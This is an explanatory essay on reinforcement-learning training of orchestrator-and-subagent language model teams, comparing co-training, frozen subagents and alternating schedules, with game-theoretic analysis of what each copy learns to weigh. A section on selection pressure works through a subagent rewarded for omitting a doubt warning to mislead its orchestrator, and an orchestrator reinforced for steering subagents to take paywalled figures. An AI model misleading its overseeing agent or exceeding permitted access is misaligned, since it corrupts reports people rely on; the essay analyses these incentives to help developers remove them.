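The results also depend on how well each design is implemented. Wu and colleagues co-train a shared network with LEAD-RL, in which a judge labels each subagent report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report can't receive a negative advantage when the team fails, and a harmful one can't receive a positive advantage when the team succeeds. On BrowseComp, this raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points over co-training that gives every agent the same credit, and it cut the steps on the critical path by 24.5%. Their controls include an orchestrator-only variant, but these figures compare two forms of co-training. If orchestrator-only training narrowly beats one form of co-training, it might therefore not beat a better one.

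Orchestrator-only training also needs a fair test. Wu and colleagues point out that if a developer trains an orchestrator with frozen subagents and then runs both roles on the updated weights, the subagents are no longer the ones the orchestrator learned to work with. This could make the design look worse in evaluation than it is. Hong and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate networks for the two roles.

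In nearly all these studies, the researchers had developed one of the methods they compared. They had more reason to refine their own method than the baseline, even if they treated the baseline fairly. Lee and colleagues' subagent experiment is the main partial exception, because they recommended the simpler system even though the more elaborate one performed slightly better.

Repeating the comparison enough times to be sure which design performs better takes a lot of compute. Xu and colleagues needed about 3,000 H100 GPU-hours to train their 4-billion-parameter team. Three runs each of co-training, orchestrator-only training and single-agent training could take up to 27,000 GPU-hours if every run used as much, and a larger model would need more. The largest model described here that was trained both ways is the one Hong and colleagues used. It is far smaller than K2.5, for which Moonshot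 reports no co-trained run.

Freezing the subagents saves little computation because the system still has to generate their text. Xu and colleagues found that generating rollouts took nearly 90% of the time in each training step, so freezing would shorten a step by only about 10% even if it removed all the remaining work. Zhang also identifies rollouts as the main contributor to training time. Larger savings come from reducing the compute needed to run the subagents, as Moonshot did by starting with small ones, or from replacing their reports with recorded answers, as Lee and colleagues did.

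Co-training takes more memory when each role has its own network, because training a network requires room for gradients and other quantities that a frozen one doesn't need. Hong and colleagues used 64 H800 GPUs for their co-trained system and 32 for the single agent. They compared the systems after equal numbers of training steps rather than with equal compute. Given the same compute as a co-trained system, an orchestrator-only system could train for longer or sample more rollouts per question, which might reduce co-training's lead.

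## Can the roles be trained in turns, or the frozen subagents renewed?

Developers can train one role at a time against a fixed copy of the other, in a single pass or in repeated turns. They can also replace the frozen subagents with newer checkpoints as training goes on. Both schedules keep the learner's environment fixed for a while, so the learner doesn't have to adapt to a partner that is changing at the same time. But when the roles have to suit each other, the order and length of the turns can determine which solution training reaches.

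### Two styles and two habits

Suppose an orchestrator writes instructions in one of two styles. Style A lists every step, and style B states only the goal. The subagent has two habits: with habit a it follows instructions literally, and with habit b it plans its own search. The team's success rates are:

| | Habit a | Habit b |
|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Style B | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Let p be the probability that the orchestrator uses style B, and q the probability that the subagent uses habit b. The average score is

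$$J = 0.6(1-p)(1-q) + 0.2(1-p)q + 0.3p(1-q) + 0.9pq = 0.6 - 0.3p - 0.4q + pq$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = q - 0.3, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = p - 0.4$$

So the orchestrator does better by moving towards B only when q is above 0.3, and the subagent does better by moving towards b only when p is above 0.4. Training starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, where the team scores 0.46.

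| Schedule | Final p | Final q | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Orchestrator to convergence, then subagent | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Subagent to convergence, then orchestrator | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Both at once, in small steps at equal rates | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

With the subagent frozen at q = 0.2, the orchestrator settles on style A. If the subagent then trains with an orchestrator that always uses A, it drops habit b. Further turns don't help, because a change by either role alone would lower the score from 0.6 to 0.3 or 0.2.

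When both roles train at once, p falls at first, but q rises twice as fast as p falls. When q reaches 0.3, p is still about 0.57, and from then on both rise. Training the subagent first also works, because the orchestrator already uses style B often enough to make habit b worthwhile.

The result of simultaneous training also depends on the starting point. If both probabilities start at 0.1, both derivatives are negative and the team ends at Aa with 0.60. At equal learning rates, the team reaches Bb only if p + q starts above 0.7. From the original starting point, the team ends at Aa if the subagent learns less than a quarter as fast as the orchestrator.

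### One pass through the roles

In *Mixture-of-Minds*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a team to answer questions about tables in a single pass. A planner outlines the reasoning, a coder writes and runs a program that transforms the table, and an answerer writes the answer from the results. The planner and answerer together do roughly what an orchestrator does, while the coder is closer to a subagent.

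The training data had correct answers but no model plans or programs. Zhou and colleagues therefore had the untrained team try several plans for each question, several programs for each plan and several answers for each program. If any answer was correct, they kept the plan and program behind it as references. They then trained the roles with GRPO in this order:

1. The planner earned 90% of its reward for similarity to a reference plan and 10% for correct format.
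2. The coder worked from the trained planner's plans. Half of its reward depended on how closely its program's output matched the reference output. The rest depended on whether the program ran, which operations it used and its format.
3. The answerer worked with the trained planner and coder. It earned 90% of its reward for an exactly correct answer and 10% for format.

Each role therefore trains with the finished versions of the roles before it. The planner never adapts to the trained coder, and its reference plans are those that worked with an untrained coder and answerer. If the trained coder could handle shorter or more ambitious plans, this schedule would not train the planner to write them.

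Accuracy on TableBench, a set of 836 questions about tables, was as follows, in per cent:

| Base model | Single agent, trained with GRPO | Untrained team | Team trained in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.9 | 14.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 47.4 | 57.4 |
| Gemma3-27B | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.7 | 49.7 | 59.9 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.0 |

The trained team beat the trained single agent by about 4 to 9 points. Training added between 2 points, for the largest model, and 32, for the weakest. Zhou and colleagues compare the team with single agents and with its own earlier stages, but not with a team whose roles were trained simultaneously. The results therefore show that a single pass can work well, but not whether it does worse than simultaneous training.

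The last stage of training often helped most. On data analysis questions, the Qwen3-8B team scored 21.4% before training, 21.2% after the planner and coder had trained, and 38.3% after the answerer had trained too. The answerer was the only role whose reward depended directly on the correct answer, and the only one that trained with the final versions of both others. Either could explain the larger gain, and training the roles in a different order would help separate the two explanations. Scores rose at every stage in only eight of the 12 combinations of model and task, so a gain for one role didn't always improve the team's score.

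*Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) describes the opposite order. The executor first learns to follow plans from a frozen planner, and is then frozen while the planner trains. Its developers call this alternating training, although each role is trained only once. As in the two-style example, starting with the executor makes sense if the planner's instructions are already good. *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) warns that an executor trained under a poorly matched frozen planner performs worse than a single agent.

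### Repeated turns

If the roles take turns before either has converged, the orchestrator can still change its mind after the subagent improves. In the two-style example, let each update change a probability by 0.01 times its derivative, and give the orchestrator the first turn. The table shows p and q after each turn:

| | Turns of 100 updates | Turns of 200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 |
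| Orchestrator's first turn | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Subagent's first turn | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Orchestrator's second turn | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Subagent's second turn | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| Orchestrator's third turn | 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| Subagent's third turn | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0 |
| End of training | Bb, 0.90 | Aa, 0.60 |

Turns shorter than 150 updates lead to Bb, and longer turns lead to Aa. At exactly 150 updates, each round reduces the distances to p = 0.4 and q = 0.3 to a quarter, and the team converges to that point, with a score of 0.48.

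*Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025) presents MOAT, which alternates between aligning a planner and fine-tuning the agent that turns its subgoals into actions. The paper claims to prove that performance never falls during training and that training converges. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't guarantee a good final result. In the two-style example, long turns also raise the score every time, from 0.46 to 0.52 to 0.60, but it then stops improving well short of 0.90.

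*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measured comparison of alternating and simultaneous updates. One network plays both a planner, which writes a list of sub-goals called a blueprint, and an executor, which carries them out in order. Each training iteration has two halves. In the first, the planner writes several blueprints for the same task, the executor tries each one, and the update counts only the blueprints' tokens. In the second, the executor makes several attempts at the best blueprint, and the update counts only the executor's tokens. Training therefore compares each blueprint with others for the same task, and each of the executor's attempts in the second half with others at the same blueprint.

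Jin and colleagues tested variants of this method with a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Success rates were, in per cent:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating, best blueprint | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Alternating, random blueprint | 89.7 | 81.5 |
| Both roles at once | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Single agent with GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |

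Training the two roles in turns beat training them simultaneously by 6.8 and 9.3 points. GiGPO, a stronger single-agent method, reached up to 90.8% on ALFWorld and 75.2% on WebShop, so the two-role system beat it only when the roles were trained in turns.

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to non-stationarity. That may be part of it, but their roles swap at every iteration, and in the two-style example such short turns would behave almost exactly like simultaneous training. The alternating version may also have benefited from comparing executions of one fixed blueprint, or from more updates. It makes two per iteration, which is twice as many if the simultaneous version made only one.

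Alternating between roles can also disturb the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. Most optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, so one role's first updates can still reflect gradients from the other role's turn. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, reset these averages at each switch. They trained one model both to use tools and to predict its own next tool call, alternating four updates on tool use with eight on prediction. After a warm-up stage of imitation, this raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 44.1% to 61.2% for Qwen3-4B, while task success rose slightly, from 26.6% to 27.7%. The two jobs have different rewards and neither delegates to the other, so the result mainly shows that a shared network can alternate between jobs without losing its first skill.

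DEPART, a system for web tasks, comes closer to an orchestrator with subagents. A planner directs one executor that examines screenshots and another that clicks and types (Hsu, Xu and colleagues, *DEPART*, 2025 workshop paper). Zhang lists a later version with a method called HIMPO, which alternates between training the planner and the executors and gives each role its own reward. Hsu and colleagues did not test alternating training in the workshop paper, where they used prompting alone and left reinforcement learning for later. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, dividing the work among three agents raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 12.1% to 17.0%. With Claude 3.7, the rate rose from 35.8% to 46.1%, but two agents did just as well as three.

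Training the roles in turns takes extra computation. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) compares training only a planner with training a planner and an actor on shared weights. Planner-only training scored 68.3% on Amazon shopping tasks, against 48.8% for joint training. On the other three sets of tasks, it did better on one, tied on one and did worse on one. The researchers attribute joint training's weaker results to the shared network mixing up the two roles. They suggest that separate networks with alternating updates might help, but expect this to roughly double the computation needed for training. Much of that computation would go to rollouts, since each role needs fresh ones for its own turn.

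### New subagents for an old orchestrator

Renewal means replacing the frozen subagents with a newer checkpoint while training only the orchestrator, as Moonshot did when it switched from small subagents to larger ones. After the switch, some of what the orchestrator has learned may no longer be true.

The effect of replacing the frozen subagents depends on how the new ones differ. If they respond to the same instructions in the same way but make fewer mistakes, the orchestrator's learned way of instructing them still works, and the score should rise immediately. *E³-Orch* found gains of this kind when it gave an orchestrator unfamiliar executors. If the new subagents need different instructions, the team can perform worse even if they are more capable.

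The orchestrator that has settled on style A with a frozen subagent scores 0.52. Replacing the subagent with one that uses habit b 80% of the time lowers the score to 0.28, although the new subagent would score 0.78 with an orchestrator that used style B. The orchestrator can learn to switch only if it still tries B occasionally. If it uses B in 1% of rollouts, only 8% of groups of eight contain a B rollout. In all the other groups, GRPO compares A only with A, which gives the orchestrator no information about B. Frequent renewal avoids some of this difficulty by changing the subagents before the orchestrator has almost stopped trying other styles.

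*JoMoHa* (2026) gives a small real example of a choice that depends on the partner's checkpoint. It trains an Engineer, which writes the program around a model, and a Solver, which uses that program to do tasks. Two programs both scored 95.0% with an earlier Solver, but with a later Solver one stayed at 95.0% and the other scored 96.5%. The 1.5-point difference may be chance, but if it isn't, testing only with the earlier Solver would have missed it.

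In the same experiments, the results of joint training depended heavily on how it was done. Training the Solver with a frozen Engineer reached 90.5%, while training both without special coordination reached 88.5%. Adding a schedule raised the joint result to 92.0%, and the full method, with three further changes, reached 97.0%.

How often subagents would need renewing to approach co-training depends on where the new checkpoints come from. If the subagents are trained on the team's results between renewals, the schedule is equivalent to training the roles in turns. It approaches co-training as the turns get shorter, and in the two-style example, turns of fewer than 150 updates are short enough. Real systems will have different limits, which developers can't calculate in advance. At each renewal, they could test the current orchestrator with both the old and the new subagents. A lower score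 with the new subagents would suggest that the orchestrator had adapted too closely to the old ones and that the next turn should be shorter.

The other possibility is to copy the orchestrator's latest weights into the subagents, without training on the subagents' own text. Copying more often does not make this co-training, because the updates still don't reward or penalize the subagents' own work. If the weights are copied after every update, the subagents run on the orchestrator's current weights, but their tokens are still masked in training.

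### Live weights with masked tokens

Under this arrangement, the subagents change only as a side effect of training on the orchestrator's text. Training the network to write clearer delegation prompts might also make the subagents' reports clearer, or it might make a subagent more likely to plan when it should be searching. Either change can affect the subagents' goals as well as their performance.

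In the two-style example, sharing weights between the roles can help or hurt the team. Suppose the update follows only the orchestrator's derivative, q − 0.3, but the shared weights make q change by the same amount as p and in the same direction. Both probabilities fall from the original starting point, and the team ends at Aa with 0.60, compared with the 0.52 it would reach with a frozen subagent. If q instead changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, the orchestrator stops learning at p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, where the team scores only 0.48.

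In the first case, the score initially dips slightly below its starting value of 0.46, although every update looks like an improvement when only the orchestrator's change is counted. Including the missing derivative would have revealed the drop. With a truly frozen subagent, small enough steps along the orchestrator's exact gradient can't lower the score, because nothing else changes.

The first half of each HiMAC iteration works in this way. Jin and colleagues describe the executor as fixed while the planner learns, but it is fixed only while it tries out the blueprints. The update that follows changes the network that plays both roles. The second half then trains the executor on its own actions, which can correct harmful side effects on the executor but may cause new ones for the planner. Removing the second half would leave an orchestrator trained on live shared weights with masked executor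 tokens. The ablations don't include that version, so we can't tell from the results whether the side effects would help or harm without the correction.

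## Which instances' consequences does each trained copy learn to weigh?

Reinforcement learning makes text more probable when higher scores tend to follow it, no matter which instance did the work in between. An instance's training can therefore take account of consequences that other instances cause. Which consequences count depends on whether the instance's tokens are in the loss and which reward multiplies them. The update rule determines the selection pressure, meaning the behaviour that the updates favour, but it doesn't determine what goals the trained model ends up with.

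### From the update rule to the selection pressure

Suppose instance i has read the text c and might write a next. Let $Q_i(c,a)$ be the average reward that training would assign to this instance's text if it wrote a and every instance then carried on as it does now. Let $V_i(c)$ be the average of $Q_i$ over everything the instance might write after c. If training could adjust each choice separately, the average push towards a would be

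$$\text{push}_i(c,a) \;\propto\; m_i\; d_i(c)\; \pi(a \mid c)\,\big[\,Q_i(c,a) - V_i(c)\,\big]$$

where $m_i$ is the mask and $d_i(c)$ is how often the instance finds itself with the context c. The bracket compares the future after a with the future after the alternatives. It covers the later work of every instance, as long as that work affects the reward. Work that other instances finished earlier makes the score noisier but gives no push on average, because nothing the instance writes now can change it.

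An orchestrator trained alone has a mask of 1 and an outcome reward, so training reinforces it for everything that follows from its instructions. If an instruction leads a subagent to do something the developer would dislike, such as taking figures from behind a paywall, and the score improves, training reinforces the orchestrator for giving that instruction, even though the subagent wrote the commands.

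A frozen subagent's text has a mask of 0, so training reinforces it for nothing, not even for a remark that rescues the table.

A co-trained subagent's text has a mask of 1, and its reward usually includes the final outcome, which depends on what happens after the subagent returns its report and stops running. In the system of Xu and colleagues, a subagent can affect its siblings only through what the orchestrator writes after reading its report. For instance, the subagent that lists the shipping companies could add that several of them publish their accounts in yen. The remark doesn't improve the list, but the orchestrator can pass it on to the subagents that look up revenues. If the table improves as a result, training reinforces the remark.

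A subagent trained on the team's score also learns to weigh how its reports affect the orchestrator's actions, and this can reward it for misleading the orchestrator. Suppose a subagent finds a figure that is right with probability 0.3. If it marks the figure as doubtful, the orchestrator leaves the cell blank. If it omits the warning, the orchestrator copies the figure into the table. When the reward counts correct cells and doesn't penalise wrong ones, the honest report earns 0 and the misleading one earns 0.3 on average.

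### Finishing the subtask or helping the siblings

Training a subagent to improve the team's result can conflict with training it to do well on its own subtask. For example, a subagent might have two options. If it takes action x, it spends all its effort on its own subtask and earns a local score of 0.9, and the team succeeds with probability 0.50. If it takes action y, it spends some of that effort on notes that help its sibling subagents, which lowers its local score to 0.7 but raises the team's probability of success to 0.65.

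Hong and colleagues give the final answer a weight of 0.4 in the subagent's reward and the local rating a weight of 0.5. Leaving out the format term, which is the same for both actions, the rewards are

$$R(x) = 0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.65$$

$$R(y) = 0.4 \times 0.65 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.61$$

| What the subagent's training counts | Reward for x | Reward for y | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|---|
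| Nothing (frozen) | none | none | neither |
| Local score only | 0.90 | 0.70 | x |
| Final outcome only | 0.50 | 0.65 | y |
| M-GRPO's weights | 0.65 | 0.61 | x |

So two co-trained subagents can come under opposite pressures in the same situation. With a team weight $w_T$ and a local weight $w_L$, training favours y only if the gain to the team outweighs the loss on the subtask:

$$0.15\, w_T > 0.20\, w_L, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w_T > \tfrac{4}{3}\, w_L$$

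In M-GRPO the team weight is 0.4, only 0.8 times the local weight. If their sum stayed at 0.9, the team weight would have to exceed 0.51 for y to win.

The threshold of four thirds is specific to this example. If y lowered the local score by only 0.05 and helped the team as much as before, its reward under M-GRPO's weights would be 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.685, which is higher than x's. When helping raises the team's score by 0.15, it increases the subagent's reward as long as it lowers the local score by less than 0.12. M-GRPO's local term therefore reduces the influence of consequences for the rest of the team but does not eliminate it.

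The way M-GRPO compares rewards slightly discourages subagents from helping their siblings. It compares each subagent's reward with the mean over all 64 subagent texts for the question, including those of its siblings. If help raises one sibling's local rating by 0.3, that sibling's reward rises by 0.15 and the mean by about 0.002, so the helper's own reward falls by about 0.002 relative to the mean. This effect is much smaller than the gap of 0.04 between x and y.

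Freezing the subagent doesn't stop the team from using y, because the orchestrator can ask for it. Suppose a frozen subagent never helps its siblings unprompted but does so 60% of the time when asked. Asking raises the team's success rate from 0.50 to 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.59, so orchestrator-only training favours asking. Under M-GRPO, asking could also change the subagent's own incentives, because a judge may well rate y above x once helping is part of the subtask.

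### One network in every role

When several instances run on the same weights, one update changes all of them. To see what this adds, imagine giving each of n instances its own copy of the weights, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_n$, and then tying the copies together. By the chain rule, the gradient of the team's expected score J is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta_1 = \dots = \theta_n = \theta}$$

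Each term measures how the score would change if only instance i behaved slightly differently. Training updates the shared network along the sum of these terms, so it selects the network for what all its copies do together.

With an outcome reward, the same consequences count for a given piece of text whether or not the roles share a network. Even a separate subagent network, trained only on the final answer, would be pushed to help the other subagents. Sharing matters when a habit has different effects in different roles. Suppose double-checking every figure raises the score by 0.03 when the orchestrator does it but lowers the score by 0.01 for each of five subagents that does it. The sum is −0.02, so training discourages the habit in every role unless the network can learn to behave differently under the two prompts. A separate orchestrator network would keep the habit. An orchestrator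 trained alone with frozen subagents would also keep it, because freezing removes the five negative terms.

The rule for assigning rewards also matters. In M-GRPO, all the subagents run on one network, so its gradient also sums their terms, but each text gets its own reward. If one subagent helps another get a better local rating, that rating reinforces the text of the subagent that was helped.

### A driver who can't tell the exits apart

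Game theorists studied decision makers of this kind long before language models. An agent has imperfect recall if it later lacks information that it had earlier. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an interpretation that closely fits a team of instances, in which the "agent" is an organisation whose members share the same interests, act at different moments and can't tell one another everything. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts team games with limited communication as an example of imperfect recall. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the case of one program that runs as many instances, none of which has access to everything the others know.

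Piccione and Rubinstein's central example is an absent-minded driver. He has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. If he continues with probability p at any exit he reaches, his expected payoff is

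$$U(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. In a language model team, the two exits would be two instances with the same weights and exactly the same text in their contexts. The derivative, 4 − 6p, is the sum of a pull from each exit:

| p | Pull at the first exit (4 − 3p) | Pull at the second exit (−3p) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
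| 2/3 | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +1.3 | −2.7 | −1.4 |

At the optimum, the pulls are still strong but cancel each other out. Two drivers with separate policies, one for each exit, would each follow their own pull and get the full payoff of 4.

Piccione and Rubinstein found the example paradoxical. If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every exit, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an exit under this plan, he should think it equally likely to be either one, and leaving now would then be worth 2 on average. Nothing has changed since he made the plan, yet he wants to abandon it. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning stage and at the exit differ but are consistent. Policy-gradient training corresponds to the planning stage, because it scores complete trips and adjusts the policy for all of them, so using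 it doesn't require settling the dispute.

Tewolde and colleagues connect the gradient to two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about and holds the choices of other copies fixed. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence that copies in the same position choose likewise. The gradient changes every copy at once, which resembles the evidential view. But for small changes, Tewolde and colleagues prove that

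$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \mu(a \mid I)} = \text{Fr}(I) \cdot \text{EU}_{\text{causal}}(a \mid I)$$

Here $\mu(a \mid I)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $I$, and $\text{Fr}(I)$ is the expected number of times the agent is in that situation. $\text{EU}_{\text{causal}}$ is the causal expected utility of taking the action once, where the agent's probability of being each copy is proportional to how often that copy's position occurs. For the driver at $p = 2/3$, continuing and leaving both have a causal expected utility of 1.6, so he has no reason to change. In general, the strategies that the gradient cannot improve are exactly those that give the agent no causal reason to change in any situation it can reach.

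A strategy can satisfy the causal test and still be poor. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which the agent can't tell its two moves apart and earns 5 only if it takes one particular action at the first move and a different one at the second. Always taking a third action earns 0, and the gradient there is zero because changing only one move never earns the 5. The best mixed strategy earns 1.25 on average. The team in the earlier example that settled on style A and habit a was similarly stuck, because neither role could gain by changing alone. Training therefore selects for good joint behavior only when small changes lead to it.

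These results assume a finite game, an exact gradient and a strategy whose probabilities can change independently in each situation. Language model training meets the first condition if contexts and outputs have a maximum length, but it estimates the gradient from samples and clips it. The model also uses the same weights in every context, so a change that improves its behavior in one can make its behavior in another worse. The driver's exact situation is rare, because two subagents with different prompts can learn to act differently. But almost every rollout involves imperfect recall in the broader sense, since each instance lacks most of what the others have read.

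Averaging can also change what training selects for. In WideSeek-R1, Xu and colleagues divide each rollout's update by its number of instances. If each exit the driver reaches counts as one instance, and the baseline is his current average payoff, the average update to p becomes proportional to

$$2 - p - 1.5\,p^2$$

in place of 4 − 6p. It is zero at p ≈ 0.87, where the driver earns 1.21 instead of 1.33. A trip that ends at the first exit contains a single decision with full weight, whereas the decisions on longer trips get half weight each. The early failure therefore counts for too much, and training makes the driver too reluctant to leave. Xu and colleagues introduced the averaging for good practical reasons, and the effect on a real team may be small. But with this averaging, the network no longer follows the gradient of the team's average score exactly.

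### When no single copy could do better

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) bears on where shared training can end up. It studies games in which all players receive the same payoff and interchangeable players use the same strategy. Such a strategy is locally optimal if these players cannot raise the payoff by all making the same small change to it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a locally optimal strategy is also a Nash equilibrium, so no single player could raise the payoff by switching to another strategy, however different.

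The proof relies on very small shared changes almost always affecting one player at a time. Suppose one copy out of ten could help the team by taking a new action. If all ten each take it with probability 0.001, the chance that exactly one does is about 0.0099, and the chance that two or more do is about 0.00004. When the probability is small enough, the benefit of the single change therefore outweighs any harm from several copies changing at once, so the original strategy can't have been a local optimum.

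Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If both taxis must use the same strategy, their best option is for each to toss a coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5. Neither taxi can raise that average by changing only its own strategy, because the other is still tossing a coin. Two subagents with the same prompt and two rankings to consult would face the same problem. An orchestrator can solve it by naming a different ranking in each prompt.

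The theorem extends to different roles if every copy is equally likely to get each role. The strategy is then a complete plan for acting as either the orchestrator or a subagent. If co-training on a shared network reached such an optimum, freezing the subagents there and training the orchestrator further couldn't raise the score, since any improvement would require at least two copies to change.

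WideSeek-R1 comes close to meeting the conditions on payoffs and strategies, since all its instances share one network and one reward. M-GRPO doesn't meet them, because it gives the orchestrator and the subagents separate networks and different rewards. Local optimality is the hardest condition to check, because a developer who stops training after a fixed number of steps doesn't know how close the weights are to an optimum. Emmons and colleagues prove an approximate version of the theorem for small departures from the conditions, but it depends on a constant that varies from game to game. Their proof also assumes that a strategy can shift a little probability to one action without changing anything else, which a network with shared weights generally can't do. For language models, the theorem therefore suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that changing one copy will bring few easy gains.

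Even where it applies, the guarantee covers only changes to one copy at a time. If one taxi slightly favours passengers going home, the other does better by always serving those going to work, and the pair can drift to the better arrangement, which is worth 2. Emmons and colleagues looked for the best shared strategy in randomly generated games with two to five players. That strategy was unstable in this sense in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. It was always stable in games where the reward is highest when everyone chooses the same action.

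### Myopic training and hidden incentives

A developer may not want training to pressure subagents to influence the orchestrator or their siblings. Evan Hubinger and other AI safety researchers have discussed myopia as a possible safeguard. Training is myopic if it rewards a model only for results within its own short episode, so that the model is under no selection pressure to influence anything later. Rewarding a subagent only for a rating of its own report is myopic in this sense, provided the judge ignores what other instances do with the report. Adding a score for the final answer extends the subagent's horizon to the end of the rollout, but none of these rewards extends it to later rollouts.

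*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a short-sighted reward doesn't always produce short-sighted behaviour. It calls an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. Under freezing, helping siblings would still raise the team's score, so the incentive to help remains present, but freezing hides it from the subagent.

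Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and costs 1 at the next step. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should therefore defect, even though constant cooperation earns more in the long run. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method did learn to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each was still trained only on its immediate reward. The outer selection compared agents by their performance, which favored those that had been cooperating because they were receiving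 the rewards of their earlier cooperation.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed without any outer selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated at the previous step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards that it didn't cause. Q-learning's value estimates can reflect this correlation.

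Something similar could happen to a team with purely local rewards. Suppose an orchestrator calls one subagent after another, and each can leave notes for the next. Leaving notes lowers the writer's own rating by 0.1 and raises the next subagent's by 0.2. A policy-gradient method that rewards each text for its own rating favours leaving no notes, and ratings settle at 0.6. But if a developer runs the training ten times and keeps the version with the highest average rating, that will be a version that leaves notes, with an average of about 0.7. The developer has then selected for help that the training did not reward. Using the team's score to choose a frozen checkpoint can have the same effect.

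Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment so that another learner benefits from its investments. This nearly eliminated the problem in their simple tests, although with ten learners and very frequent selection, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. Subagent training could similarly mix notes from different versions within a rollout, so that a version's ratings depend less on its own helpfulness.

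### Removing one route to the reward

A developer could also keep the outcome reward but exclude some of the ways in which a subagent can raise it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram allows an incentive to control some variable only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action to that variable and on to its reward. Here are the chains that run through other instances:

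| Whose training | Reward | Other instances on the way from action to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, with frozen subagents | Final outcome | The subagents |
| Frozen subagent | None | None |
| Co-trained subagent | Local rating only | None, if the judge sees only the report |
| Co-trained subagent | Includes the final outcome | The orchestrator and siblings called later |

Freezing the subagents removes the chain that starts at a subagent but not the one that runs from the orchestrator through the subagents, so training still pushes the orchestrator to steer them.

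A path-specific objective leaves chosen arrows out of the causal diagram when it computes the reward. It scores an action as if the protected variable had taken the value it would have had under a default action. In the example with x and y, let x be the default and the siblings' work the protected variable. The trainer would then score y as if the siblings had never received the notes. If the team would succeed with probability 0.45 in that case, because the subagent did its own part less well, y would get a reward of 0.45 and x would get 0.50, so training would favour x without any local rating.

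Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary experiments can't, in general, measure such effects when they extend over more than one time step. Language model teams may be an easier case, because the software controls which text each instance reads. The software could give the siblings the default report and the orchestrator the real one. This would take extra rollouts and discard the cooperation a developer may have wanted from co-training.

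The method removes the incentive to influence something, but it doesn't prevent influence as a side effect. The same is true of freezing and local rewards. A subagent could still mislead the orchestrator through a careless summary. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where accidental influence is unlikely to do much harm.

### From selection pressure to goals

Training on the final outcome favours y, but it doesn't determine why a model would choose y. The model might come to value the team's score or its siblings' success, or it might only have a habit of adding notes about currencies. In training, all of these could produce the same text and receive the same updates, but they would lead to different behaviour in new situations. For instance, if a sibling were doing something the user had forbidden, a model that cared about its siblings' success might help, while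 one with the habit would only add a note.

Pressure toward y may change nothing if the subagent almost never tries it, because training then has no good results to reinforce. A model may also help other instances without any pressure from the current training, because it learned to be helpful earlier.

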